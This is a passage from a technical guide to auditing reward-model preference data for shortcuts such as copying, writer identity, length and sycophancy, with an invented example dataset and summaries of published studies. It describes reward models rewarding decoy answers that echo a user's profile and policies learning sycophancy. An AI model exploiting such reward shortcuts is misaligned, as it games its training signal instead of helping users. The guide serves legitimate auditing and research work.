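Mao and colleagues also define a prompt-free margin, d, for a single pair. They choose d so that σ(margin − d), averaged over the prompts that could have produced the responses, equals one half. For example, if a pair has margins of 1, 2 and 3 under three equally likely prompts, d is 2. If the margin under the real prompt is 3, only the remaining 1 depends on that prompt. To repair the problem, their training method favours pairs with small prompt-free margins.

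Another way to rescore is to replace every prompt with one bland instruction, such as "Please respond." Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) did this with released reward models in *Poolwise*. Across prompts, the correlation between the average score of a prompt's responses and their average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. They warn that the fixed instruction may be unlike the inputs the models were trained on. The result also concerns each prompt's average, which cancels out of the margin between two responses to the same prompt, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how far a preference label depends on the prompt.

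### Preference training without the image

A partial-input test can also compare policies. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small model that answers questions about images, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once with every image removed. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 0 to 6 and checks them for invented content, the policy trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

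The test left little room for the images to help. Ordinary DPO had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so a policy could match it without learning much from the pairs. The comparison also can't show whether text alone was enough to predict the labels or whether the labels depended on the images in ways that DPO failed to pick up.

Wang and colleagues responded by changing the training objective. They kept the DPO loss and added a term that compares the same chosen answer under two images:

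−log σ(r(image, question, chosen) − r(cropped image, question, chosen))

Here r is DPO's implicit reward, and the cropped image is a random part of the original that shows too little to support the answer. The text is identical on both sides of the comparison, so only the image can produce a reward margin. Another term, −log σ(r(image, question, chosen) − δ) with δ set to zero, pushes the chosen answer's reward above zero. This counters a known side effect of DPO, which can make chosen answers less likely as long as the likelihood of rejected ones falls further.

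The score rose to 2.96, and the share of answers with invented content fell from 56% to 42%. Without the image term the score was 2.36, so that term accounts for most of the gain. Cropped images worked better than unrelated ones (2.96 against 2.81), probably because a model can spot an unrelated image too easily. The score improved most on questions with a false premise about the picture, from 1.50 to 4.17. The policy also became more cautious, mentioning 67.4% of the objects present on another benchmark, compared with 74.1% after ordinary DPO. These gains show that the images contained useful information, but not that the original preference labels depended on it, since the added term introduces its own comparisons.

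Human labels can show the same pattern. In the emotion dataset that Yang and colleagues studied, people watched a video and chose the more accurate of two descriptions. A seven-billion-parameter judge given only the descriptions scored 66.5 on a balanced accuracy measure, and one also given the video frames and sound scored 66.8. On 310 pairs with descriptions of similar length, the scores were 65.6 and 65.3. The video seems to have added nothing, but neither judge was good at the task. A stronger model that interprets facial expressions better might find information in the video that these judges missed.

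### Partial scores that are no surprise

Sometimes the visible part of the input should predict the label. *Increasing the Difficulty of Automatically Generated Questions via Reinforcement Learning* (Thorne, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) describes preference pairs for a reward model meant to recognise difficult reading-comprehension questions. The researchers gave three question-answering models the questions in part of SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, and counted how many models failed on each. They then paired questions about the same passage and preferred the one that more models had failed, leaving out pairs with equal counts.

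The reward model picked the harder question 63.66% of the time without the passage and 70.69% of the time with it. By the corrected measure, it kept 66% of its above-chance accuracy without the passage. A question that combines several conditions is often harder whatever passage it refers to, so this result doesn't make the dataset faulty. The passage added seven points, as expected if difficulty also depends on where and how the text gives the answer. Thorne and colleagues made the pairs by rule, without human comparisons, and the test gives some reassurance that the rule produced labels related to the passage.

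Other legitimate preferences need even less context. A reader can recognise garbled grammar, an insult or an arithmetic error without knowing what the user asked. The target accuracy for a response-only test is therefore not always 50%. A useful way to set it is to read the pairs that the response-only model gets right with high confidence and judge whether the dataset's makers would accept the reason for preferring each chosen response.

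### Cutting off the end of the response

The hidden part can also be text that the policy itself has to produce. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both responses in three public preference datasets to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens, trained reward models on the result, and tested them on RewardBench. With the Skywork dataset, the reward model scored 75.9% when trained on either full responses or the first halves, 76.4% with the first 40%, and about 70% with the first third or quarter.

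They found similar results with DPO. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval before training. The rate rose to 24.9% after training on full Skywork responses and 25.2% after training on half-responses, but was only 21.1% after training on quarter-responses. The second half of each response therefore contributed little to the overall score in either kind of training.

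With half-responses from Skywork, the overall score stayed flat only because large changes cancelled out. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's Chat pairs fell from 80.7% to 73.2%, while its accuracy on Reasoning pairs rose from 70.4% to 77.7%. With another dataset, RLHFlow, the overall score rose from 66.0% to 72.2%, almost entirely because accuracy on Reasoning pairs rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. The Reasoning category includes the mathematics pairs in which the answer's format reveals the label, so some of these changes may come from a shift in the model's preference for one format and have little to do with reasoning.

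The truncation result doesn't prove that there is a shortcut, for two reasons. First, many answers state their conclusion at once and then explain it. If someone asks whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, the first few words can be enough to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Second, cutting both responses to half their length leaves the longer one still longer, so the test doesn't hide length, the best-known surface cue. An auditor can also hide length by keeping the same fixed number of tokens from each response and leaving out pairs in which either response is shorter than that.

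Qi and colleagues also trained separate reward models for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness on UltraFeedback. Their average accuracy was 88% on both full and half-responses, 79.5% on the first fifth and 70.5% on the first tenth. The result for the first tenth is perhaps the most useful to an auditor, because a tenth of a response rarely contains enough to judge whether the whole response is true. If the opening of a response predicts its truthfulness label well above chance, the auditor should check for stock phrases and differences between the models that wrote the responses.

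### Measuring what the prompt adds

Accuracy measures only whether a model picks the right response, so it doesn't reflect changes in confidence. A prompt that raises the model's probability for the chosen response from 55% to 95% doesn't change accuracy, but one that raises it from 49% to 51% does, because the model now picks the right response.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta's *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2022) offers a finer measure. The V stands for a family of models, such as all the reward models that one can get by training a given base. Usable information is the amount by which an input reduces the uncertainty about the label for the best model in that family. Applied to preference pairs, the gain from the prompt is

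gain = H(label | responses) − H(label | prompt and responses)

Each H is the lowest average value of −log₂ p(correct label) that a model in the family can reach with that input. The auditor retrains one model for each input and estimates H from held-out pairs. With the two responses in random order, H is 1 bit if the best model can do no better than give each label a probability of 1/2, and 0 if it always gives the correct label a probability of 1.

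Because the measure depends on the model family, a gain of zero means only that this kind of model couldn't use the prompt. A stronger base model might show a larger gain on the same pairs, as might have happened with the emotion videos. The measure also penalizes overconfidence heavily. A wrong prediction made with 99% confidence adds a penalty of 6.6 bits, so the auditor should first calibrate both models on separate data.

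The same calculation works for a single pair. If the response-only model gives the recorded label a probability of 30% and the full-input model gives it 90%, the prompt adds log₂(0.9/0.3), or about 1.6 bits. An auditor can sort pairs by this number to choose which to read. In pairs with high values, the prompt makes the recorded label much more likely. Pairs with strongly negative values, where the prompt makes that label less likely, may be mislabeled.

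### The invented dataset, subset by subset

For the invented dataset of 10,000 pairs, the auditor trains a response-only reward model and a full-input one by the same recipe. The auditor does this five times, holding out a different fifth of the prompts each time, so that every pair gets a score from a model that did not train on it. The last column gives the gain in bits, assuming for simplicity that within each subset a model is equally confident in every pair and its confidence matches its accuracy.

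| Subset (invented) | Pairs | Responses only | Full input | Share of above-chance accuracy kept | Gain from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, human labels | 4,000 | 58% | 68% | 44% | 0.08 bits |
| B, profile for one writer | 3,000 | 91% | 94% | 93% | 0.11 bits |
| C, damaged copies | 3,000 | 88% | 90% | 95% | 0.06 bits |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 76.9% | 82.4% | 83% | 0.08 bits |

The problem is concentrated in subsets B and C, although the pooled result, in which the prompt adds 5.5 points, suggests a moderate problem throughout. In B and C, a model can find nearly all the winners without reading the prompt. In A, the responses alone predict little, and the prompt adds ten points. A has only 40% of the pairs but supplies 4.0 of the 5.5 points.

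Pooled accuracy also depends on the share of pairs from each subset. If the developers generated another 3,000 pairs by B's method, pooled full-input accuracy would rise from 82.4% to 85.1% even if accuracy on every subset stayed the same. The developers could easily mistake this for progress, although they would have added more of the pairs that least require a model to read the prompt.

The score for A is about ten standard errors above chance, so the responses contain a weak cue. It could be length, which was suggested in the record as the first thing to test, or better writing. The auditor can leave A unchanged for now.

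B's score is more informative. The recorded rule for B was to pick the response that repeats more of the profile, but the response-only model never saw a profile. The model probably learned that an answer mentioning someone's diet, job or city was the one written with the profile. The makers want answers to use such details only when they matter, and this rule would reward using them even when they don't.

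In C, the auditor has to read some pairs before drawing a conclusion. Part of the 88% may be legitimate, because a damaged answer that now contradicts itself is worse whatever the question was. But the makers would not accept a trace of the editing as a reason to mark an answer worse. The auditor has already removed the opening "Here is the edited response:" and can remove any other trace that turns up, then train the response-only model again. If the score falls sharply, much of it depended on that trace. A small fall would mean that other traces of the editing, or the errors themselves, predict the label almost as well.

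The prompt adds the most percentage points of accuracy in A but the most bits of information in B, because going from 91% to 94% removes a third of the remaining errors. The extra accuracy in B may come from a copying rule, since the stored prompt contains the profile and the full-input model can match each response against it. The auditor can find out how much of the gain comes from copying by training a third model that sees the question and the responses but not the profile.

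### What a high score leaves open

A high partial score shows that a model could do well without the hidden part, but a model trained on the full input may still use that part. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*. They edited premises to create 600 evaluation examples and checked whether RoBERTa, a language model trained for inference on data with known artifacts, changed its answer when the premise changed. It often did, even when the hypothesis alone pointed to a different label.

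The image reward models of Li and colleagues did worse. For each model, they trained a text-only partner on the same data, then split the pairs of a different dataset by whether the partner ranked them correctly. The full-input models were on average 39.5 points more accurate on the pairs their partners ranked correctly than on the rest. Some of this gap may reflect difficulty, since a pair that is hard for one model is often hard for another. But a gap that large would be surprising if the full-input models relied mostly on the images.

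So the same test result can occur with a model that uses its context and with one that mostly ignores it. The difference may come from the base model, the task or the training data, and an auditor has to test the trained model to find out whether it uses its context.

A partial-input model can also help with training. In each update, Li and colleagues multiplied a pair's loss by

text-only loss / (full-input loss + text-only loss)

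If the text-only model has a loss of 0.1 on a pair and the full-input model has a loss of 0.3, the pair gets a weight of 0.25. If the losses are swapped, the weight is 0.75, so training gives more weight to pairs that are hard to judge from the text alone. Average accuracy on other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the models' own datasets fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The method needs some pairs on which the text-only model fails. It would have fewer of these in POVID, where that model was right on 99.5% of held-out pairs. It could also give extra weight to wrongly labelled pairs, because the text-only model will tend to fail on those too.

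### What a low score can miss

A score near 50% doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber's *Misleading Failures of Partial-Input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with artificial datasets in which a trivial pattern determines the label but is visible only in the full input. They also found a milder case in SNLI, where a hypothesis-only model that was given some simple patterns from the premise solved 15% of the examples that earlier work had classed as hard.

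A small change to subset B would have the same effect. Suppose the main model had received the right profile for the chosen response and another user's profile for the rejected one. Both responses would then mention a diet, a job and a city, so a model given only the responses could not tell which details belonged to the user. Its accuracy could drop from 91% to about 50%, but the copying rule would still work, because only the chosen response would mention Leeds to a user who lives in Leeds.

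## Testing for copying and echoing

To find a rule that compares the response with the profile, the auditor can count the words each response shares with the input and check how often the chosen response shares more. Hiding the profile can't reveal such a rule. Counting shared words doesn't require a trained model, but it also doesn't show whether a model trained on the pairs relies on the words themselves or on their meaning. The auditor needs purpose-built examples to distinguish the two.

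### How augmentation makes copying pay

Subset B rewards copying because only the writer of the chosen response saw the profile. A rubric shown to only one writer has the same effect. Data can also reward copying when developers start with a response and have a model write a prompt to suit it, because the model tends to reuse words from the response in the prompt.

In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 training pairs the same way as subset B of the invented dataset. GPT-4o-mini was given a description of the user (a persona) when writing the chosen response but not the rejected one. They trained small reward models on these pairs together with 3,632 pairs from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated answers. For comparison, they trained the same base models on the HelpSteer2 pairs alone.

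Each test pair comes with a persona and a human verdict. In the easy pairs, one answer suits the persona and the other is generic or suits it badly. In the medium and hard pairs, both answers are personalised to some degree and the difference is subtle. The table gives accuracy on questions written for a particular user, before and after adding the persona pairs to the training data.

| Base model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
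|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.6% → 85.9% | 61.6% → 68.3% | 54.7% → 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.6% → 88.7% | 64.3% → 71.2% | 62.7% → 64.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 71.7% → 88.5% | 64.2% → 71.5% | 57.3% → 61.0% |

The accuracy gains are 17 to 52 points on easy pairs, about 7 on medium pairs and 2 to 4 on hard ones. A rule that favours the answer with more personal detail would produce this pattern, because it can't easily separate two personalised answers. A crude but genuine grasp of personalisation would produce it too, as would a preference for longer answers. When Tao and colleagues had a published reward model rate each answer's verbosity, the more verbose answer was the right one in 84% of easy pairs and 61% of hard ones. An auditor therefore can't infer copying from a gain in accuracy, and has to measure the overlap.

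### Scoring responses by overlap

ROUGE-1 is a common measure of how much two texts overlap in single words. For example, "The nurse lives in Leeds" and "A nurse in Leeds can eat lentils" share three words, "nurse", "in" and "Leeds". That is three of the five words in the first sentence, a recall of 60%, and three of the seven in the second, a precision of 43%. The usual combined score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total length of both texts, here 6/12, or 50%. If a word is repeated, the number of matches is the smaller of its counts in the two texts.

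To turn this into a test, the auditor picks a source text that the model will see, such as the question, the profile or the rubric, and computes each response's overlap with it. The response with the higher overlap wins. With ties counted as half, the rule's accuracy is

(pairs in which the chosen response overlaps more + ½ × ties) / all pairs

The auditor should run the rule separately on each source text, because a rule that works on the profile may fail on the question. It helps to reduce words to their stems, so that "break" matches "breaking", and to drop very common words such as "in". If the dataset has reference answers, the auditor can run the rule on those too, though a high score there has a different meaning, as explained below.

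Adding words to a response can raise its recall but never lower it, so a rule based on recall partly measures length. One remedy is to repeat the test on pairs of similar length. Another is to measure overlap with the profile of a different user, chosen at random. Any accuracy above 50% with the random profile can't come from copying this user's details, and probably reflects length or the general vocabulary of profiles.

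In subset B, the chosen response has the higher recall of the profile in 2,640 of the 3,000 pairs, or 88%. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the dataset.) The full-input reward model scored 94% on the same pairs, so picking the response with the higher recall, without using the question, comes within six points of the model's accuracy.

Some of this repetition may be welcome, because the makers want answers to use the profile when it matters. The auditor can have a judge mark the questions where it matters and report the rule's accuracy separately for the rest. A chosen response that brings in the user's job to explain how to remove a wine stain trains the model to use the profile when it is irrelevant. The 360 pairs in which the rule fails are also worth reading, since they are the only evidence in B against it.

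### The precedent in language inference

Research on natural language inference, where the partial-input test began, also offers a model for testing overlap. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the hypotheses in a training set that were made up entirely of words from the premise, then built examples on which this overlap cue fails. In the MultiNLI training set, 2,158 such hypotheses followed from the premise and 261 did not. The rule that such a hypothesis follows was therefore right 89% of the time, about as often as the copying rule in subset B.

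Even the 261 exceptions were weaker evidence against the overlap rule than they appeared, because in 133 of them the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those by learning a separate shortcut about negation and still apply the overlap rule to everything else.

To find out what models had learned, McCoy and colleagues wrote templates for sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". They used five templates on which the overlap rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 examples of each. They did the same for two narrower rules, about runs of consecutive words and complete clauses. They chose nouns that could plausibly fill either role, so that a model couldn't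 get the answer from knowing, for example, that books can't read.

The resulting test set is called HANS. Four models that scored well on MultiNLI were almost always right when the rule gave the right answer, but when it gave the wrong one they mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, the strongest of them, scored 39% on one kind of overlap example but 0% when the subject and object changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

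BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, because earlier work had found it good at grammatical tasks that require this, but the training data gave it too little reason to use the ability. The data did contain some evidence against the rules, since a model that received the grammatical structure of each sentence did noticeably better on the two narrower rules after the same training. Current models are far stronger than any of these, so they are unlikely to score the same percentages. An auditor can still reuse the test design, which has matched examples on which the rule succeeds and fails.

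### Swaps, paraphrases and decoys

A profile swap applies this design to personalised pairs. The auditor takes one question and two users with profiles P₁ and P₂, and has the same model write response y₁ for P₁ and response y₂ for P₂. The trained reward model then scores both responses under both profiles:

match effect = [r(P₁, y₁) − r(P₁, y₂)] − [r(P₂, y₁) − r(P₂, y₂)]

Suppose y₁ scores 2 points higher than y₂ when the prompt contains P₁, and 1 point higher when it contains P₂. The match effect is 2 − 1 = 1. Anything that raises y₁'s score equally for both users, such as its length, cancels out.

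The match effect should be large for some questions and close to zero for others. A vegetarian and a meat-eater who ask for a dinner recipe need different answers. If they ask how to sharpen a kitchen knife, their profiles shouldn't change which answer is better, so a large match effect would mean that the model rewards mentions of the profile even when they don't improve the answer.

Paraphrasing the profile shows whether the effect depends on exact words. The auditor rewrites "vegetarian, works as a nurse, lives in Leeds" as "eats no meat or fish, looks after patients on a hospital ward, has a flat in West Yorkshire's largest city", and leaves the responses unchanged. If the match effect remains, the model is using the meaning of the profile. A sharp drop suggests that the model was matching words, provided it understood the paraphrase. The auditor can check that understanding by asking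 the base model whether the user eats meat.

Paraphrasing wouldn't expose a model that interprets the profile correctly but still rewards every mention of it. Decoys, which are responses that repeat the words of the source text but fail the request, can expose such a model. For the question about knives, a decoy might be "As a vegetarian nurse in Leeds, you mostly cut vegetables after long shifts, so keep your knives within reach." The competing response explains how to hold the blade against a whetstone and doesn't mention the user.

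In the running example, the auditor writes 300 such tests, with the decoy and the real answer similar in length and written by the same model. The reward model trained on the invented dataset picks the decoy in 210 of them, or 70%, give or take about 5 points. Random choice would pick it half the time, so the reward model systematically favors an answer that doesn't help.

To confirm the cause, the auditor replaces the personal details in each decoy with those of another user and runs the tests again. If the model now mostly picks the real answer, it was choosing the decoys because they matched the user's profile. If it still picks the decoys, it may favor personal detail in general, or the chatty tone that tends to come with it.

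Real data can supply decoys too. In one example from Tao and colleagues, a user asks for adventure films with inventive action scenes. The rejected answer, which they class as over-personalised, names the same film series as the chosen one but works in the user's bicycle, physics notebook and game sketches. Pairs like this show that people do mark an answer down for needlessly using the profile, so dataset makers can include them without inventing a preference.

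### Rubric words in a personalised benchmark

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, present 2,830 test pairs that they say contain no stylistic shortcut. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that pairs each question with the user's earlier posts and a rubric, which lists about five aspects the user wants an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash received the rubric and up to ten related posts, and wrote two answers of up to 100 words. One prompt presented the aspects as things the user expected to see, while the other presented them as things the user did not expect and that the model should avoid. The answer that covered the aspects was the chosen one.

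Both writers saw the profile, which removes the fault in subset B, but the instruction to avoid the rubric can lead the rejected answer to miss the question. In the published example, a bored doctoral student asks whether to tell their supervisor, and one aspect of the rubric is "Communication with Supervisor". The chosen answer recommends an open conversation. The rejected answer suggests a change of research topic and never mentions the supervisor, so a reward model can mark it down for not answering the question, without using any information about the student.

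Human ratings suggest that this happened more than once. On a five-point scale, the chosen answers averaged at least 4.97 for relevance in each of three subject areas, and the rejected ones at most 4.63. The helpfulness gap was 0.4 to 0.7 points. Ma and colleagues describe the two sides as differing only in personal alignment. The gap in personal alignment is much larger (at least 4.84 against at most 1.49), but the gaps in relevance and helpfulness are too consistent to ignore.

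They tested reward models and general language models without the profile or the rubric. Gemini-3-Flash did best, scoring 72.4% to 75.9% depending on the subject area, compared with 97.8% to 99.1% when it was given the rubric. They attribute the above-chance results without a profile to overlap between what these users want and what most people want, and the supervisor example fits this explanation. They then ran three checks for surface cues.

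One check measured word overlap with ROUGE-1. The chosen and rejected answers score about 0.40 against each other, so their vocabulary is fairly similar. Against the rubric, chosen answers score 0.30 to 0.34 and rejected ones 0.18 to 0.21, a ratio of roughly 1.6 to 1.8. Ma and colleagues conclude that adherence to the rubric, not surface similarity, separates the answers. But the same ratio would appear if counting rubric words were enough to identify the chosen answer.

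A ratio of averages also can't show how often such a count would succeed. On the arts questions, the average gap is 0.138. If the gap followed a bell curve across pairs, the copying rule would pick the chosen answer 92% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 75% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.20. Ma and colleagues don't report the rule's accuracy, although anyone with the data could compute it in minutes.

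Ma and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on style alone. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and the other used features like sentence length and punctuation. The classifiers scored 61% to 65%, which the researchers take to mean that style doesn't reliably identify the chosen answer. But these scores are at least about three standard errors above chance. They are probably for judging single answers, in which case the classifiers would do better when comparing two. Under standard assumptions (bell-shaped scores and unrelated errors), 65% on single answers corresponds to about 71% on pairs, which is as accurate as most of the reward models were without the profile.

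For the paraphrase check, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rewrote every answer in different words. The average overlap between chosen and rejected answers fell from 0.404 to 0.344, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by −2.1 to +0.8 points. This is fair evidence that the models weren't relying on particular phrases. The check can't rule out copying from the rubric, because none of the models was given the rubric.

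Copying becomes possible in another experiment by Ma and colleagues. They trained a model to predict the rubric from the profile and added its predictions to the reward model's input, which often raised accuracy above the level without a profile. To find out how much of the gain comes from matching words, one could paraphrase the predicted aspects, or add decoys that name every aspect but give no advice about any of them.

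Rubric overlap may also be something the benchmark should reward, since a good answer to someone who wants advice about a supervisor will almost inevitably contain the word "supervisor". The evidence therefore doesn't show that the benchmark has a copying fault. But the claim to have ruled out shortcuts is too strong, because a weak stylistic cue remains and nobody has tested the most obvious lexical one.

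### Prompts written to fit the responses

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) works in the opposite direction, fitting prompts to existing responses. For each of 1,097 starting prompts, language models wrote four responses in clearly different styles, such as a terse legal definition and a chatty explanation. Another model saw all four and wrote a new prompt for each response that would make that response the best choice. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, so a reward model is tested on four responses and twelve prompts for each starting prompt.

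This design has a strength that most augmented data lack, because every response is the right answer to its own prompts and a wrong answer to the others. A rule based only on the responses would therefore get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right, whatever cue it used, and would find the best of four a quarter of the time. Of 24 model configurations, the best reached 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on choosing among four. Two DPO-trained policies used as reward models scored about 55% on pairs, not far above the 50% they would get by ignoring the prompt.

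The design offers no such protection against copying. The instructions forbade the prompt writer to use style labels like "formal" or "concise", but not to reuse words from the target response. The quality filter may have encouraged copying, because judges rated each prompt partly on how well it would elicit the content of its response. In the published example, which is about armed robbery, one prompt includes "break it down" and its matching response includes "Breaking it down".

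Paraphrasing didn't reliably reduce the overlap either. Another prompt in that example asks for the crime's "constituent elements", and both of its paraphrases changed this to "essential elements", the phrase in the matching response. The paraphraser had instructions not to copy long stretches of the original prompt, but these don't prevent a paraphrase from sharing wording with the response.

Zhou and Li report no overlap baseline. If one scored well above 50%, some of the models' success could come from shared words, and if it beat 70%, counting shared words would outperform every model they tested. The baseline must count each tie as half correct, as above. Zhou and Li count a tie as an error, which probably explains why a model that gave each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10 got only 30% of the pairs right.

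### Rebuilding the prompt from the response

We have so far treated overlap as a possible problem, but Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use something close to it as a remedy in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They reason that a response that addresses its prompt should contain enough information to reconstruct what the prompt asked for, while padding and flattery don't help with this. If so, measuring how well the prompt can be reconstructed from a response could help a reward model ignore them.

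Their method represents the prompt as a vector x, taken from a middle layer of a language model. It represents the response as a vector u, a long list of features of which only 192 are active at once. A linear map, the prompt decoder, learns to predict x from u:

error = ‖Lu + b − x‖²

Here L and b are the learned weights, and a low error means the response closely reflects its prompt. The decoder was trained on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, so that what the four had in common would stand out from any one writer's habits.

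On 300 test prompts, the decoder's error was lower for the chosen response than for a longer or more flattering rewrite of it in 87.7% of cases. The decoder did no better than chance (48.7%) at telling chosen responses from rejected ones, so it measures something other than overall quality.

Lu and colleagues trained a reward model by adding k × (error of the chosen response − error of the rejected one) to the margin inside the usual loss, where k sets the strength of the effect. In the ideal case, the trained reward equals the ordinary reward minus k times the error. A nine-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

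By the same equation, anything that lowers the error raises the reward, and restating the question looks like an easy way to lower the error. The theory behind the method assumes that a response consists of a part that depends on the prompt and an artifact that doesn't. Flattery and padding roughly fit that description of an artifact, but a restated question changes with every prompt, so under the theory it would count as legitimate content.

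Lu and colleagues didn't test this. They concede that the score may favour answers that are on topic but wrong, and their handling of refusals suggests the same. The decoder can treat a refusal as off-topic, so they switched off the extra term when the chosen response had a much higher error than the rejected one. Accuracy on safety pairs still fell slightly, from 89.7% to 88.2%.

Restating the question might help less than this reasoning suggests, because the decoder learned from ordinary answers and could predict erratically when an answer opens by echoing the prompt. To test this, one could take a few hundred prompts and compute the error on each for a correct answer, the same answer with the question repeated at the start, and a wrong answer with the question repeated at the start. If the wrong answer with the repeated question often had a lower error than the plain correct answer, restating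 would be creating a new copying rule.

### Agreement with a stated opinion

A word count will miss a reply that echoes the user's opinion with "You're right". When the user states a belief in the prompt, a person or a language model has to mark which response agrees with it more. The auditor can then score the rule of picking that response in the same way as the copying rule.

The auditor needs to split that score by whether the user is right. For example, the user might be right in 700 of 1,000 such pairs and wrong in 300. If the more agreeable response is chosen in 665 of the 700 and 120 of the 300, the rule scores 78.5% overall. Most of this is harmless, since agreeing with a correct statement is usually correct. The auditor needs to examine the 120 pairs that reward agreement with a mistake. For questions of taste or politics without a right answer, the auditor can swap the opinion in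 the prompt and compute the match effect as before, using opinions instead of profiles.

An audit of the pairs can miss data that causes sycophancy. The strongest recent evidence that preference data can cause sycophancy is the OLMo 3 result of Blank and colleagues, but the pairs behind it rarely showed a user correcting the assistant. The agreement rule would have had almost nothing to score and would have flagged no problem. The trained policy therefore needs to be tested even when the audit is clean.

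The prompt decoder's success with flattering rewrites is evidence that it resists a flattering tone. The rewrites added compliments and enthusiasm but kept every fact and opinion. In one example, a plain answer about whether tacos are Mexican had an error of 0.771, and a version that opened with "Absolutely!" and praised the dish throughout had an error of 0.777. The comparison doesn't test whether the decoder would resist an answer that endorses a false belief. Such an answer might have a low error, because endorsing a claim often involves restating it.

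### When copying is right

Some tasks require copying. If a tenant gives an assistant a lease and asks how much notice to give, a good answer repeats the figure in the lease and may quote the clause. In well-made pairs for this kind of task, called grounded answering, the better response will often overlap more with the document, so a high score for the copying rule is no reason to change the data.

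Overlap with a good reference answer can even serve as a reward. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested this with BLEU, a measure from machine translation. It counts the runs of one to four words that a response shares with one or more references, and penalises responses that are too short. On about 900 pairs from a public site where users compare chatbots, they let the response with the higher BLEU score win and compared the result with the users' choices:

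| Rule for picking the better response | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from a strong model such as GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

Chang and colleagues also used BLEU as the reward in reinforcement learning. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 using the 8-billion-parameter reward model. Random rewards gave only 35.3, so the gain came from the references and not from the training procedure alone. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gap between the two methods was larger, with BLEU scoring 33.8 and the reward model 36.2.

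This works because the reference is an answer that the policy has no access to while writing, so a response can share many words with it only by giving similar facts in a similar form. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The response with the higher BLEU score shares the figure 6.1 billion and the two language labels with the reference. The method is weak where good answers can differ widely, as in mathematics. It also depends on the references; those from the smallest model were a worse guide than response length.

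The profile in subset B differs from a reference answer in two ways. It describes the user instead of answering a question, and it sits in the prompt, where the policy can easily copy from it. A reference answer would be just as easy to exploit if a developer put it in the policy's prompt.

For grounded answering, the auditor needs decoys that copy the wrong passage. In the lease example, the decoy could quote the deposit clause word for word, at the same length as the correct quotation. Both responses then overlap equally with the document, and a model can pick the right one only by finding the clause that answers the question.

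## Testing whether the label gives away the writer

When most chosen responses come from one model, person or editing step, a reward model can usually predict the label by recognising that source, without comparing the response with the question, the profile or the lease. In subset C of the invented dataset, this works for every pair because the second model's edited copy is always the rejected response.

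Some writers really are better than others, so a reward model that prefers a strong model's answers to a weak one's may be judging them well, or it may only have learned to recognise the strong model's style. Counting and classification can show whether the writer's identity predicts the label. To test whether a reward model relies on that identity, an auditor needs pairs in which it doesn't predict the label or predicts the wrong one.

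### Counting wins by writer

The auditor lists every combination of writers in the dataset and counts how often each one wins. A rule that always picks the more frequent winner, and guesses when both responses have the same writer, has an accuracy of

(wins by the more frequent winner in each combination, added up + ½ × same-writer pairs) / all pairs

On Huang and Goyal's pairs of Gemma and Mistral responses, this rule scores about 70% with the reward model's labels and 100% with the fixed ones. A reward model that scored 70% on the first set of labels would have done no better than this rule, which uses only the name of the model that wrote each response.

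The rule's score depends on what the auditor counts as a writer. If each model counts as one writer, the rule scores 65% on the invented dataset. It is right on all of C but no better than chance on A and B, where the main model wrote both responses. If the auditor instead counts the main model with the profile and the main model without it as two writers, the rule is also right on all of B, and its score rises to 80%.

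### Recognising the writer from the text

A reward model receives the text of a response but not the writer's name, so the auditor next trains a classifier to identify the writer from a single response. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, using 10,000 training responses from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% by chance. With four smaller models, it scored 96.3%. Asking the smaller models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered this only to 93.0%, and asking for plain text without formatting lowered it to 91.4%, so controlling length or format does little to hide the writer.

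Newer models are also easy to tell apart, and their choice of content can identify them even when their wording can't. In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) repeatedly asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, for ranked lists of ideas. They grouped ideas that meant nearly the same thing, then tried to identify each model from which ideas it listed and how high it ranked them. They were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

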